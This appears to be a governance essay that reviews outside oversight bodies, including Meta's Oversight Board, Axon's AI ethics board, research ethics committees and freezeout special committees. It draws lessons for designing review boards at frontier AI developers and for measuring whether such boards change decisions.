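Meta published the Oversight Board's charter in 2019, and the board issued its first rulings in January 2021. Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals can bring a case about a post, and Meta can refer one itself. The board decides whether the post should be allowed on the platform, and Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to those recommendations publicly but may reject them. Meta can also ask for an advisory opinion before it changes a policy.

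Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 binding decisions by Meta's Oversight Board, or about three a month since the first rulings, and mention no case in which Meta disobeyed. That is a good record of compliance, but the decisions cover a very small share of what people post.

A Cambodian case shows how differently Meta treats the Oversight Board's orders and advice. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then the prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a speech streamed on Facebook, and Meta left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. Meta obeyed the board's order to remove the video but refused its recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Suspending a serving prime minister could have harmed Meta far more than deleting a video.

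In its best-known case, the Oversight Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the Capitol riot of January 2021. The board upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date. It required the company to set a proper penalty within six months but left the choice of penalty to Facebook, which chose a two-year suspension. Facebook also declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, so even a board with binding powers may have to rule on incomplete information.

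Meta's compliance with these rulings is weak evidence that a company would obey a veto over a product or a deal. Meta has usually already acted on the post, can reverse itself in minutes, and loses hardly any revenue if the board is wrong. A frontier developer that had to cancel a release or a $500 million investment would have a much stronger reason to resist. Meta's compliance does show that a large company can routinely accept orders from outsiders, which some people doubted when the board began.

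### How much of the board's advice Meta takes

The recommendations are more relevant because they can change rules that apply to billions of posts. Yoshino and Lemos count more than 300 recommendations and say that Meta has adopted about 75 per cent "either whole or in part". This is the board's own count. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* restates the figure as the share that Meta "implemented", which makes it sound firmer than it is.

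Meta publishes its own reports on the recommendations. They sort each one by whether Meta will implement it fully or partly, is assessing whether it is feasible, already does what the board asked, or will take no further action. The board looks for published evidence that Meta has done what it promised, and also records progress on unfinished work. The two sets of figures measure different things, so they can't confirm each other. If Meta counts a recommendation as work it already does, the board has what it asked for but hasn't changed anything.

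In December 2022, Meta's Oversight Board published an opinion on cross-check, a programme that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and business partners extra review before Meta removed them. The board concluded that Meta had designed the programme more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, which Meta had claimed was its purpose. The opinion is the closest the board has come to ruling on an institutional conflict of interest.

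Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the board's 32 recommendations at least in part, but only 11 in full. It rejected one to label the accounts of politicians and business partners who received the special treatment, which would have let the public see whom Meta was favouring.

The board might never have examined Facebook's cross-check programme properly without a leak. The Wall Street Journal published internal documents about the programme in September 2021, and Facebook asked the board for an opinion on it later that month. In October the board accepted the request and said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming with it about cross-check.

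Independent researchers have been more cautious than the board's members. David Wong and Luciano Floridi reviewed the academic literature, press coverage and official documents in 2022. They credited the board with making Meta's decisions more transparent, indirectly reforming its policies through recommendations, and being willing to overrule the company. But they listed narrow jurisdiction and limited impact among the board's main weaknesses. Their review covered the board's early years, so it can't be used to check the current figure of 75 per cent.

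Any adoption rate also gives the same weight to a clearer notification to users as to a change in how Meta handles its business partners. The board can raise its rate by asking for things Meta is already willing to do. A low rate might even be a good sign, if the board had spent its time on the issues where Meta was most reluctant to change.

### The policy change that bypassed the board

Meta has sometimes asked for advice before acting. In July 2022 it asked the board whether it should keep removing false claims about Covid-19. In April 2023 the board advised Meta to keep removing them while the World Health Organization still considered the pandemic a global emergency, but to reassess each of the roughly 80 claims. Two months later, after the global emergency had ended, Meta relaxed the rules in countries that no longer had a national emergency.

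On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. It did not ask its Oversight Board for an advisory opinion first. In April, when the new rules had been in force for more than three months, the board criticised Meta in rulings on individual posts for announcing the changes hastily and for publishing nothing about whether it had examined their effect on human rights. The board recommended that Meta assess that effect.

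Meta had not broken the charter, because it lets the company choose when to seek the board's opinion. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the old system had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship, and the board might have agreed with some of that. But a company that decides when to consult outsiders can leave them out of the decisions it cares about most. Automatic triggers for review would remove that choice at a frontier developer.

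### A trust that still needs new money

Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take that money back, so it can't suddenly defund the board over a ruling, but it doesn't have to add more when the money runs low.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs, and Meta was sending the board fewer cases and policy questions. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) reported that Meta had also dismantled much of its moderation system that year and handed more of the work to AI and users.

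Eight weeks later, the board announced additional funding from Meta. Its co-chair, Carozza, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the payment would secure the board's operations through 2028 and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases to it. Platformer's sources were describing what would happen after 2028, so the two accounts don't conflict.

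Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that the board did not disclose the amount of the extra funding, and that in 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. MediaPost, citing Reuters, put the new payment at $13 million, which, if correct, is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year.

There is no public evidence that Meta is cutting the budget because of the board's rulings. Platformer mentions the cost of building AI infrastructure, and Meta has been reducing human moderation generally. Whatever the reason, members who know the board may close in two years have a motive to avoid annoying its only funder.

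The board could escape this by finding other clients. One option in its talks with Meta was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. In July 2026 the board published research on how ten AI models, including one of Meta's, answered questions about political criticism. But Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the board, and that the board had no formal way to influence the companies whose models it had tested.

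### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon's ethics board comes closest to advising a company before it acts. Axon set up the board in 2018 to advise on AI products for the police. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) explains that the members were "not to formally approve particular products". Instead, Axon promised to talk to them before launching any product that raised ethical concerns. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested and ratified new ones. Members signed non-disclosure agreements that covered products in development but left them free to discuss anything Axon had made public.

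The members found that seeing a product before Axon had designed it let them suggest changes that would later have been too expensive. At first Axon spent much of each meeting presenting its ideas, and the members once learned of a project only shortly before they were due to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance and scheduling meetings around its development timetable. By June 2019 the members could report that Axon had always given them the information they asked for.

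That month they concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. They wanted far greater accuracy and equal performance across races, ethnicities and genders before they would reconsider. On the day the report came out, Axon agreed to keep the technology off its products, according to *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) by the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that provided the board's staff. The promise was not permanent. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying that the company would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time".

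Axon had told the board that none of its staff were building face matching into a product, so the company gave up a future possibility rather than something it was about to sell. It still made some sacrifice, because police agencies wanted the feature, as Smith (2025) recalled in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*. The board may have helped mainly by giving Axon a respectable reason to refuse its customers and by making a quiet reversal more embarrassing.

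Axon reversed its 2019 decision in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began to test Axon cameras that compared faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people. About 50 officers wore the cameras, and specialists reviewed the matches later at the station, the Associated Press reported. In a post, Smith called the trial early-stage field research and said that the technology had become much more accurate. He described the 2019 decision as Axon's own and did not mention the board that had asked for it.

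Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, said that Axon should publish its evaluations and that he wanted more evidence of improvement. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people, so it is doubtful that the company had met the board's condition of equal performance. The board no longer existed to check. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the provincial privacy regulator warned that it had not approved the trial. The police replied that they only had to submit an assessment. They were expected to report on the results before going further.

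### The vote on the Taser drone

Axon told the board in 2021 about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or a robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the former members' account of the review, which took more than a year. The members designed the most defensible pilot program they could, rather than debating armed drones in general, and then voted on whether even that should go ahead.

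In the pilot, police would use the drone only when approaching a person would endanger an officer, so that they might use a Taser instead of a gun. The drone could not fire until a supervisor confirmed that the shot complied with the law and policy. Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence, and the review found mixed evidence.

In May 2022 the members voted eight to four against the pilot. All of them found the decision difficult because the drone might have saved lives. According to a summary by the Policing Project, the majority considered Axon's willingness to adopt safeguards but did not trust some police agencies to enforce their own rules.

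Less than three weeks later, on 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings in schools and other public places. A gunman had attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, nine days earlier. The board had never considered this use, and it had not yet had a chance to explain its vote to Smith. Police Magazine reported that Axon expected a working prototype in 2023 and a complete system in 2024. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes Friedman as saying he had "begged" Smith not to go public without the consultation Axon had promised the board.

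Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accepted that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but objected that it had bypassed its commitment to consult them. One of the nine, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted in favour of the pilot, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. The resignations were therefore not only a protest over ignored advice.

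Smith paused the programme at almost the same time. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that he had told the Associated Press only days earlier that he was pressing ahead. The resignations may have changed his mind, but the announcement had also caused a public outcry. In his statement, quoted by Police Magazine, Smith admitted that Axon's passion for a solution had "led us to move quickly" and called the school drone "an idea, not a product".

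Axon did not abandon the idea after the pause. In January 2023 Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies, and in July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A foundation that held Axon shares proposed that the company stop developing Taser drones, and Axon argued against the proposal. In September 2023 Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the concept and had nothing for sale. It had missed, or was close to missing, its original date for a prototype, but either criticism or technical difficulty could explain the delay.

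Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council led by one of its own executives. The Markup found no public reports or operating principles for the new council, and found that Axon had removed the old board's reports from its website. In *Connected for Safety* (2026), Axon still describes the council as independent and credits it with "ongoing input and feedback." The board members who resigned drew attention to the drone but lost their access to Axon's plans, and the company could choose a quieter group to replace them.

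The members who resigned from Axon's outside board could publish their reasons under their non-disclosure agreements because Axon had already announced the drone. If Axon had continued the project in secret, they could still have resigned, but they might not have been able to explain why unless Axon kept its promise to allow a public report. A review board's members should have the right to disclose that the company has overruled or bypassed them, even if they must keep the technical details confidential.

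A veto would have stopped the pilot, but a carelessly written one might not have covered the school drones, which Axon presented as a different use of the technology. The board would have to approve the technology for a stated purpose, and Axon would have to seek approval again for any new purpose. If the four members in the minority were right, a veto would also have harmed the people whose lives the pilot might have saved.

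### Google's advisory council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning, but they could not block anything.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

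The council gave no advice, so its collapse is not evidence of whether Google would have listened. It is better evidence of employees' influence, since they had no formal power but changed a decision by Google's management in nine days. OpenAI's staff used similar pressure in 2023 to reverse a decision by the board of directors. Whether employees strengthen an outside board or destroy it depends on whether they respect its members.

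Google had chosen the members itself and announced a finished list. After that, keeping James would have angered many employees, and removing her would have looked like excluding conservatives. Public nominations or a separate formation committee might have revealed the dispute before Google committed to specific members, but they would not have settled it, because people disagreed about whose views belonged on such a council.

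### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for independence

DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and Google agreed. Neither company published the board's members or decisions. Parmy Olson reports in her book *Supremacy* (2024) that the board met once, in 2015, at the offices of SpaceX. Elon Musk attended, and by the end of that year he had helped to found OpenAI, a direct competitor of DeepMind. Rules on board members' outside interests should catch this kind of conflict.

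DeepMind's founders then sought something stronger. According to a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021, they spent years negotiating for more autonomy from Google, and one of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They argued that a single company should not control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. The Journal reported that a body of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

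Google had understandable reasons to refuse. It had paid for DeepMind, covered years of losses and wanted to use the research in its products. The founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave, and neither the public nor the staff could hold Google to a promise that outsiders could not see. The founders would have been in a stronger position before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. A developer's founders are in a similar position before each large funding round or share sale, because new investors can still choose whether to buy shares that are subject to an outside veto.

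## What outside approval has changed in other industries

Outside boards at technology companies have rarely had the power to stop a decision in advance, but disinterested people in some other fields have had it for decades. A controlling shareholder who wants to buy out the other investors usually has to bargain with a committee of independent directors, and sometimes needs those investors' votes as well. The independent directors of an American investment fund must approve the manager's contract every year. Scientists need an ethics committee's permission before they experiment on people. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times of London and The Wall Street Journal, he had to promise not to appoint or dismiss their editors without outsiders' consent.

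### Committees and shareholder votes in insider deals

In a freezeout, a controlling shareholder buys all the shares it doesn't already own. It wants to pay as little as possible, and it usually dominates the board that is supposed to get the other investors a good price. The board therefore normally appoints a special committee of independent directors, which negotiates and can refuse the deal. The deal may also require a majority-of-the-minority vote, in which the holders of most of the shares the controller doesn't own must approve it.

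Delaware's courts traditionally reviewed freezeouts for "entire fairness", which means that a judge examined both the price and how the parties had reached it. In a 2013 judgment, Strine (2013), then the head of the state's Court of Chancery, offered much more lenient review to controllers who accepted both a committee and a vote from the start. The case concerned Ronald Perelman's holding company, which owned 43 per cent of M&F Worldwide and offered $24 a share for the rest. The committee chose its own advisers and met eight times in three months. (Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law now contains a similar rule.)

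The effect of committees is hard to measure because nearly every freezeout has one, but courts have varied in how strictly they review these deals. Restrepo and Subramanian (2015), in *The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes*, studied 146 freezeouts announced between June 2001 and May 2013. In the first four years, courts reviewed mergers strictly but mostly left alone tender offers, in which the controller offers to buy shares directly from their owners. More than 90 per cent of deals of either type had a special committee.

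| Freezeouts, June 2001 to June 2005 | Mergers (strict review) | Tender offers (lenient review) |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with a special committee | 95 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Deals that also needed the minority's approval | 33 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Rise in the share price beyond the market's, around the announcement | 41 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Increase from the first offer to the last | 20 per cent | 9 per cent |

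Investors did worse in tender offers than in mergers, even though most tender offers needed their approval. This suggests that a committee bargains harder, or a controller concedes sooner, when a judge may later examine the price. In June 2005 a judge proposed the same standard for both types of deal, and the gap in returns disappeared. After allowing for other differences, Restrepo and Subramanian estimate that returns in tender offers rose by 27 to 32 percentage points relative to mergers. However, the sample contains only 37 tender offers, controllers chose which type of deal to use, and part of the convergence came from lower returns in mergers.

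Strine's ruling made votes much more common. Restrepo (2021), in *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions*, found that the share of merger freezeouts with a minority vote rose from under 40 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Premiums, increases over the first offer and completion rates did not change significantly. However, controllers who accepted a vote also got more lenient courts, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the votes. In an earlier summary of this research, Restrepo (2018) warned that freezeouts are rare and that controllers choose whether to allow a vote.

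In *MOM Approval in a World of Active Shareholders*, Rock (2018) looked at about 50 buyouts by controlling shareholders between 2010 and 2017, of which 17 depended on the minority's approval. He found no public evidence that a large shareholder had used the threat of a "no" vote to get a higher price in any of them. Investors can't easily negotiate before a deal is announced, since anyone who receives inside information usually has to stop trading. After the announcement, many shares pass to traders who profit only if the deal goes through.

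Rock found one successful block, at Cablevision, a cable company controlled by the Dolan family. The Dolans offered $27 a share in 2006 and $30 in January 2007. The special committee's refusal clearly raised the price, and further bargaining brought the offer to $36.26, a third more than the opening bid. The other shareholders then voted it down because they thought the company was worth at least $50, and the share price fell to about $26. Eight years later the company was sold for $34.90 a share, after it had given shareholders two other businesses worth perhaps $16, for a total of about $51. The shareholders may have gained nothing by voting down the offer, because $36.26 invested in the S&P 500 index in 2007 would have grown to about $54 with dividends.

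The 2013 buyout of the computer maker Dell shows how an approval rule can weaken under pressure. Michael Dell, the founder, needed the support of a majority of all shares held by outsiders, and he seemed likely to fall short. The special committee agreed to count only the shares that were voted, and in return the buyers raised the price from $13.65 to $13.75 a share and slightly increased the dividend. The deal then passed. A review board's charter should forbid changes to the approval rule while a case is open.

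Votes have a larger measurable effect where the law makes them compulsory. In 2011, Israel began to require a majority of minority shareholders to approve the pay of controlling shareholders and their relatives every three years. Previously a third had been enough, and the approval never expired. *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (Fried, Kamar and Yafeh, 2019) compares controllers and their relatives with other executives, whose pay the reform did not cover, using data on about 4,900 executives at 554 companies from 2008 to 2015. The controllers' pay fell by 13 to 17 per cent relative to what their companies' size and profits would predict, and they became about 50 per cent more likely to leave or to work for little or nothing. The true effect is probably larger, because people who left or gave up their pay dropped out of the pay figures (Fried, Kamar and Yafeh,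 *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Tunneling*, 2019).

This is the strongest of these studies because the controllers did not choose the rule or its timing. It also gives one reason the Israeli votes had more effect than the American ones. Israeli shareholders could stop a controller's pay without losing anything themselves, while shareholders who reject a freezeout lose the premium and remain in a company run by someone who wanted to buy them out cheaply.

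India introduced a compulsory vote on large insider deals at about the same time. Li (2022), in *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation*, examined 348 resolutions from the first two years. Nearly 10 per cent drew more than a quarter of eligible votes against them, compared with 0.6 per cent of other resolutions at the same companies. The companies most exposed to the rule made fewer insider deals, and the deals they still made were associated with higher profits than before. This suggests the vote discouraged bad deals more than good ones.

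Chinese data help show why it matters who appoints a reviewer. *How Shareholder Voice Shapes Board Agendas* (Malenko, Masulis and Wang, 2026) covers 1.2 million proposals put to the boards of 3,658 listed companies between 2005 and 2018. Boards rejected 0.02 per cent of all proposals and 0.07 per cent of major related-party transactions. On those transactions, directors appointed by a significant minority shareholder opposed or abstained in 0.78 per cent of their votes, compared with 0.11 per cent for independent directors and 0.05 per cent for directors appointed by the largest shareholder. Minority-appointed directors were still more likely to dissent when compared with other directors voting on the same proposal.

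Malenko and colleagues also found that companies proposed fewer insider deals once dissent had more serious consequences. After 2014, the Shenzhen stock exchange made small shareholders' opposition more visible than Shanghai did. The estimates imply that, on a board of nine, one director appointed by a shareholder with a 4 to 5 per cent stake then reduced insider deals as a share of proposals by about 1.8 percentage points more in Shenzhen than in Shanghai. That share averaged 6.7 per cent. Companies also proposed fewer insider deals that did not need a shareholder vote, probably because the same shareholders could retaliate by opposing something else.

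For a frontier AI developer, these findings are most useful when an executive has a private interest in a deal. A proposal like OpenAI's investment in Helion resembles a freezeout because the insider gains from a bad price and a committee with its own valuer can argue for a better one. The freezeout studies also suggest that the board will bargain better if a court could examine the result. But Subramanian (2005) argued in *Fixing Freezeouts* that strict review could prevent some deals that would have benefited everyone. The price data would not capture this loss, because nobody can observe the deals that controllers never proposed.

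The findings are much less informative about institutional conflicts, in which minority shareholders may profit along with the company. Researchers also have no market price they could use to judge whether a board was right to delay a release.

Companies' use of outside approval also depends on what the law rewards. *Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2026) reports that the share of freezeouts with a minority vote fell from about 80 per cent to 45 per cent after several Delaware rulings in 2022 and 2023 made such votes less attractive to controllers. Restrepo and Subramanian expect the 2025 rewrite of the law to reverse this. A developer that sets up a review board voluntarily might abandon it just as quickly if it brought no legal or commercial advantage.

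### Fund directors and the manager's fee

An American mutual fund usually has no staff. A management company creates the fund, chooses its first directors and runs its investments for a fee, set as a percentage of the assets. The conflict of interest recurs every year, because the manager wants a higher fee and the investors want a lower one. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, the manager's first contract can last up to two years, and after that a majority of the independent directors must approve each renewal. The directors must ask for the information they need to judge the contract, and the manager must supply it. They can also end the contract on 60 days' notice.

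Independent fund trustees hardly ever refuse to renew a manager's contract. In a well-known exception in 1997, the independent trustees of a fund run by Louis Navellier's firm replaced it with another manager. The new contract needed the approval of the fund's investors, who did not give it. Navellier's firm returned, the trustees left, and the firm sued them. A jury cleared the trustees, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2001. The trustees had used their power lawfully but still lost their positions and spent years in court, which is a good argument that review board members would need prepaid legal protection.

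Changes to fees are more common. Warner and Wu (2011), in *Why Do Mutual Fund Advisory Contracts Change?*, found that when equity funds changed their managers' rates, they typically raised or cut them by more than a quarter. Rates tended to rise after good performance and fall after a fund had grown, which makes it cheaper to run per dollar invested. Cuts did not tend to follow very bad results. Directors may have negotiated the cuts, or managers may have offered them to attract investors, and the contracts alone don't show which.

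Studies of board membership give mixed results. *Board Structure and Fee-Setting in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (Tufano and Sevick, 1997) found lower fees at funds with smaller boards and a larger proportion of independent directors. It also found some evidence that funds with better-paid directors approved higher fees. *Business Networks, Corporate Governance, and Contracting in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Kuhnen, 2009) found that managers and directors who had worked together before preferred to hire each other again, but that investors fared neither better nor worse as a result. These findings are all correlations, and a manager that already intends to charge low fees may be happy to appoint independent directors.

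Critics compare mutual fund fees with those paid by clients who negotiate for themselves. Freeman and Brown's *Mutual Fund Advisory Fees* (2001) calculated that managers charged equity mutual funds about 0.56 per cent of assets a year for investment advice, and public pension funds about 0.28 per cent. The fund industry replies that the services differ and that investors can move their money. In 2003, New York's attorney general, who had the power to prosecute, won a reduction that fund directors had not. The directors had approved Alliance Capital's fund fees, but the company agreed to cut them by an average of 20 per cent for five years as part of a settlement over improper trading.

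Investors can sue a fund manager over its fee, but they have rarely, if ever, won at trial. In *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010), the Supreme Court held that investors must show the fee is so large that it bears no reasonable relationship to the services and could not have resulted from arm's-length bargaining. Courts must also give considerable weight to approval by independent, well-informed directors. Court review of these fees is therefore much less demanding than court review of freezeout mergers was before 2013.

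A board reviewing an AI developer's contract with its main computing supplier would be in a similar position to that of mutual fund directors. A fund can't operate without a manager, and a developer can't train models without chips, so nobody would believe a threat to refuse the whole contract. The board would have more influence if it reviewed the contract early, while the developer still had other bidders, and could object to the price alone. It should also compare the price with what customers with no ties to the supplier pay. In *Jones*, the Supreme Court warned against relying too heavily on the fees of other mutual funds, because those fees may not come from real bargaining either.

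### Ethics committees for research on people

Of the four cases, ethics committees are the closest to a review of safety before an action is taken. In the United States they are called institutional review boards, and federal rules for them cover most government-funded research. A committee must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one who has no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse. A member with a conflict of interest may answer the committee's questions but not otherwise take part, which is stricter than the recusal Altman described in court.

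The rules also allow a university's leaders to stop a study that the committee has approved, but not to approve one that it has refused. A developer could copy this rule almost word for word.

Committees seldom refuse a study outright, but they very often ask for changes, many of them to the consent form. The costs of review and its inconsistency are easiest to see when several committees judge the same proposal.

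Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, followed one low-risk observational study through the review committees of 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One committee exempted the study from review, ten gave it a fast review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The researchers spent about 4,680 hours of staff time on approvals over 19 months.

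British research ethics committees have also disagreed. Angell and colleagues (2006), in *Consistency in Decision Making by Research Ethics Committees*, had three committees independently review the same 18 applications, and all three reached the same decision on 11. After allowing for chance, the researchers described the agreement as slight, though 18 applications are too few for a firm estimate. Some disagreement is reasonable when people weigh risks differently. But a developer refused by such a board could fairly ask whether another board would have approved the same release, so written standards and published reasons are important.

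Regulators have dealt with some of the delay. European Union rules from 2001 generally required committees to give an opinion on a drug trial within 60 days. Since 2018, the US National Institutes of Health has required most of the multi-site studies it funds to use a single committee. This saves time and removes disagreement between committees, but if that committee makes a mistake, nobody else is likely to catch it.

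Researchers who can choose their committee may look for an easy one. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that it had invented a company and a risky study of a surgical gel, then submitted the study to three commercial committees. Two rejected it, and the third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. Coast closed soon after the test became public. Private reviewers who compete for developers' business, as they could under Ball's proposal, would also be tempted to be lenient.

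The federal Office for Human Research Protections oversees the committees and can suspend an institution's research. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in a Johns Hopkins University asthma study that the university's committee had approved. The next month, the office suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, although it let much of the work resume within days. No body has comparable power over an AI developer whose review board does its job badly.

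None of this shows how many people the committees have protected. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 studies, most of which examined the committees' structure, procedures or consistency. None measured whether review made research safer for participants. This would be difficult to study because nearly all comparable research also has to go through a committee. The system does show that thousands of institutions can routinely make people wait for permission, including people whose careers and funding depend on starting.

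### Promises to protect newspaper editors

In 1981 Rupert Murdoch bought The Times and The Sunday Times. The British government could have sent the purchase to its competition authority, but instead approved it with conditions. Murdoch could not appoint or dismiss either paper's editor unless a majority of the company's independent national directors agreed, and breaking the conditions was a criminal offence.

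In March 1982, Murdoch asked Harold Evans to resign, about a year after making him editor of The Times. Evans held out for several days and then left with a settlement. The directors never voted on a dismissal because he had resigned, and nobody was prosecuted. Evans later gave his side in his book *Good Times, Bad Times*.

The directors had more effect in 2013, when the company wanted to move John Witherow from The Sunday Times to The Times. They withheld their approval at first, partly because they were concerned that the company might merge the two papers. Witherow ran The Times as acting editor for months until they confirmed him that September. In February 2022 a government minister agreed to the company's request to be released from all the conditions, which had lasted 41 years.

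In 2007, Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation agreed to pay about $5 billion for Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, worried about the paper's independence, so the two companies created a special committee of five outsiders by private contract. The contract required the committee's approval to appoint or remove the Journal's managing editor, the editor of its opinion pages, or the managing editor of the Dow Jones news service.

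Marcus Brauchli, the Journal's managing editor, resigned in April 2008, four months after the sale closed. The committee learned of it only when his departure was settled, and complained that the company should have told it sooner. It did not go to court or try to reinstate Brauchli, who had accepted a financial settlement and did not ask it to do either. The committee then approved Robert Thomson, the Journal's publisher and a former editor of The Times under Murdoch, as his successor.

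In both cases the power to veto an editor's dismissal failed because the editor resigned. An editor who has lost the owner's confidence can hardly do the job, and may prefer a payment for leaving quietly to a vote in his favour. A frontier AI developer could remove its head of safety in the same way. Two cases are too few to establish how often such vetoes fail, and the agreements may have discouraged other interference that never became public.

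If a review board has to approve the removal of safety staff, its charter should also cover resignations and settlements. The company should have to notify the board when it first asks someone to leave, and that person should speak to the board in private before any settlement takes effect. The board could publish what it had learned and refuse to approve a successor, though it couldn't force two people to work together.

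### What separates the stronger cases from the weaker ones

The table compares the bodies on four features that could explain why some of them had more effect.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it knows | What it can refuse | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special committee in a freezeout | The company's board, which the controller usually dominates | Company files and its own advisers | The deal | A court, which may examine the price |
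| Minority shareholders | Nobody, they own shares | Public documents | The deal, or in Israel the controller's pay | Company law and the courts |
| Fund directors | At first the manager, later usually the existing directors | What they request from the manager | The yearly contract | A court with a very lenient test |
| Research ethics committee | Usually the institution | The researchers' application | The study | A regulator that can suspend research |
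| The Times' directors | The company, with the existing directors' approval | What the company or staff tell them | Appointing or dismissing an editor | Criminal law, never used |
| Dow Jones committee | At first the two companies | What the company or staff tell it | Appointing or removing three editors | A contract |

The studies can separate the effects of some of these features. Across the freezeouts of 2001 to 2005, the committees stayed nearly constant while the strictness of the courts varied, so these cases are fairly good evidence that an outside court matters. The Israeli reform changed how much support a controller needed and how often the controller needed it, and the Chinese data allow a comparison of directors who had different appointers but voted on the same proposal. It is less clear whether the minority-appointed directors in China dissented more because of who chose them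 or because a shareholder who could retaliate backed them.

No study isolates the effect of information from that of enforcement. Special committees with their own advisers also had strict courts to enforce their rights, while the newspaper committees had neither early notice nor anyone willing to enforce theirs. The effect of having a special committee at all is also unknown, because the few freezeouts without one were mostly at companies that had no independent directors to appoint.

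The studies also don't compare outsiders with insiders. Special committees and fund boards are made up of directors, ethics committees are largely the institution's own staff, and minority shareholders have money at stake. The two newspaper bodies come closest to a review board of disinterested outsiders, but two companies with the same owner can't support a statistical conclusion.

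## How to tell whether a board changes decisions

Researchers can compare hundreds of freezeouts, but someone assessing a single review board may have only a few dozen cases. The number of proposals the board has refused is the easiest figure to find, but it is a poor guide to whether the board changes decisions. A low number can mean that executives no longer make bad proposals, that they fix them before the vote, or that the board approves everything.

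Nobody appears to have tested a way to measure the influence of a review board at a frontier AI developer. Such a board could borrow some measures from courts, regulators and studies of company boards. The methods for counting bypassed decisions and lost time are untested suggestions, as is the assessor's checklist.

### Two boards with the same refusal rate

Suppose executives at each of two companies, A and B, proposed about 20 deals a year in which they had a private interest. Both companies then set up review boards, and each board has refused one proposal in fifty.

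| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted proposals a year before the board existed | 20 | 20 |
| Conflicted proposals a year now | 5 | 20 |
| Share refused | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Average time between refusals | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| Conflicted deals approved each year | About 5 | Nearly 20 |

Company B's board refuses proposals four times as often, but Company A now makes about 15 fewer conflicted deals a year. Executives at Company A may have decided that a weak deal wasn't worth an independent valuation and an awkward interview. But they may also have sold their outside stakes, given up some good deals along with the bad, or split their deals to stay below the trigger. An assessor could check for splitting by adding up everything the company pays to insiders' businesses, including small contracts. If the total has hardly changed, the executives are probably splitting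 deals to avoid the board.

Ethics committees seldom refuse a study but very often require changes. Company B's board may likewise have obtained a lower price in half its cases, or it may simply approve whatever it receives. The assessor would need the first draft of each proposal to find out which.

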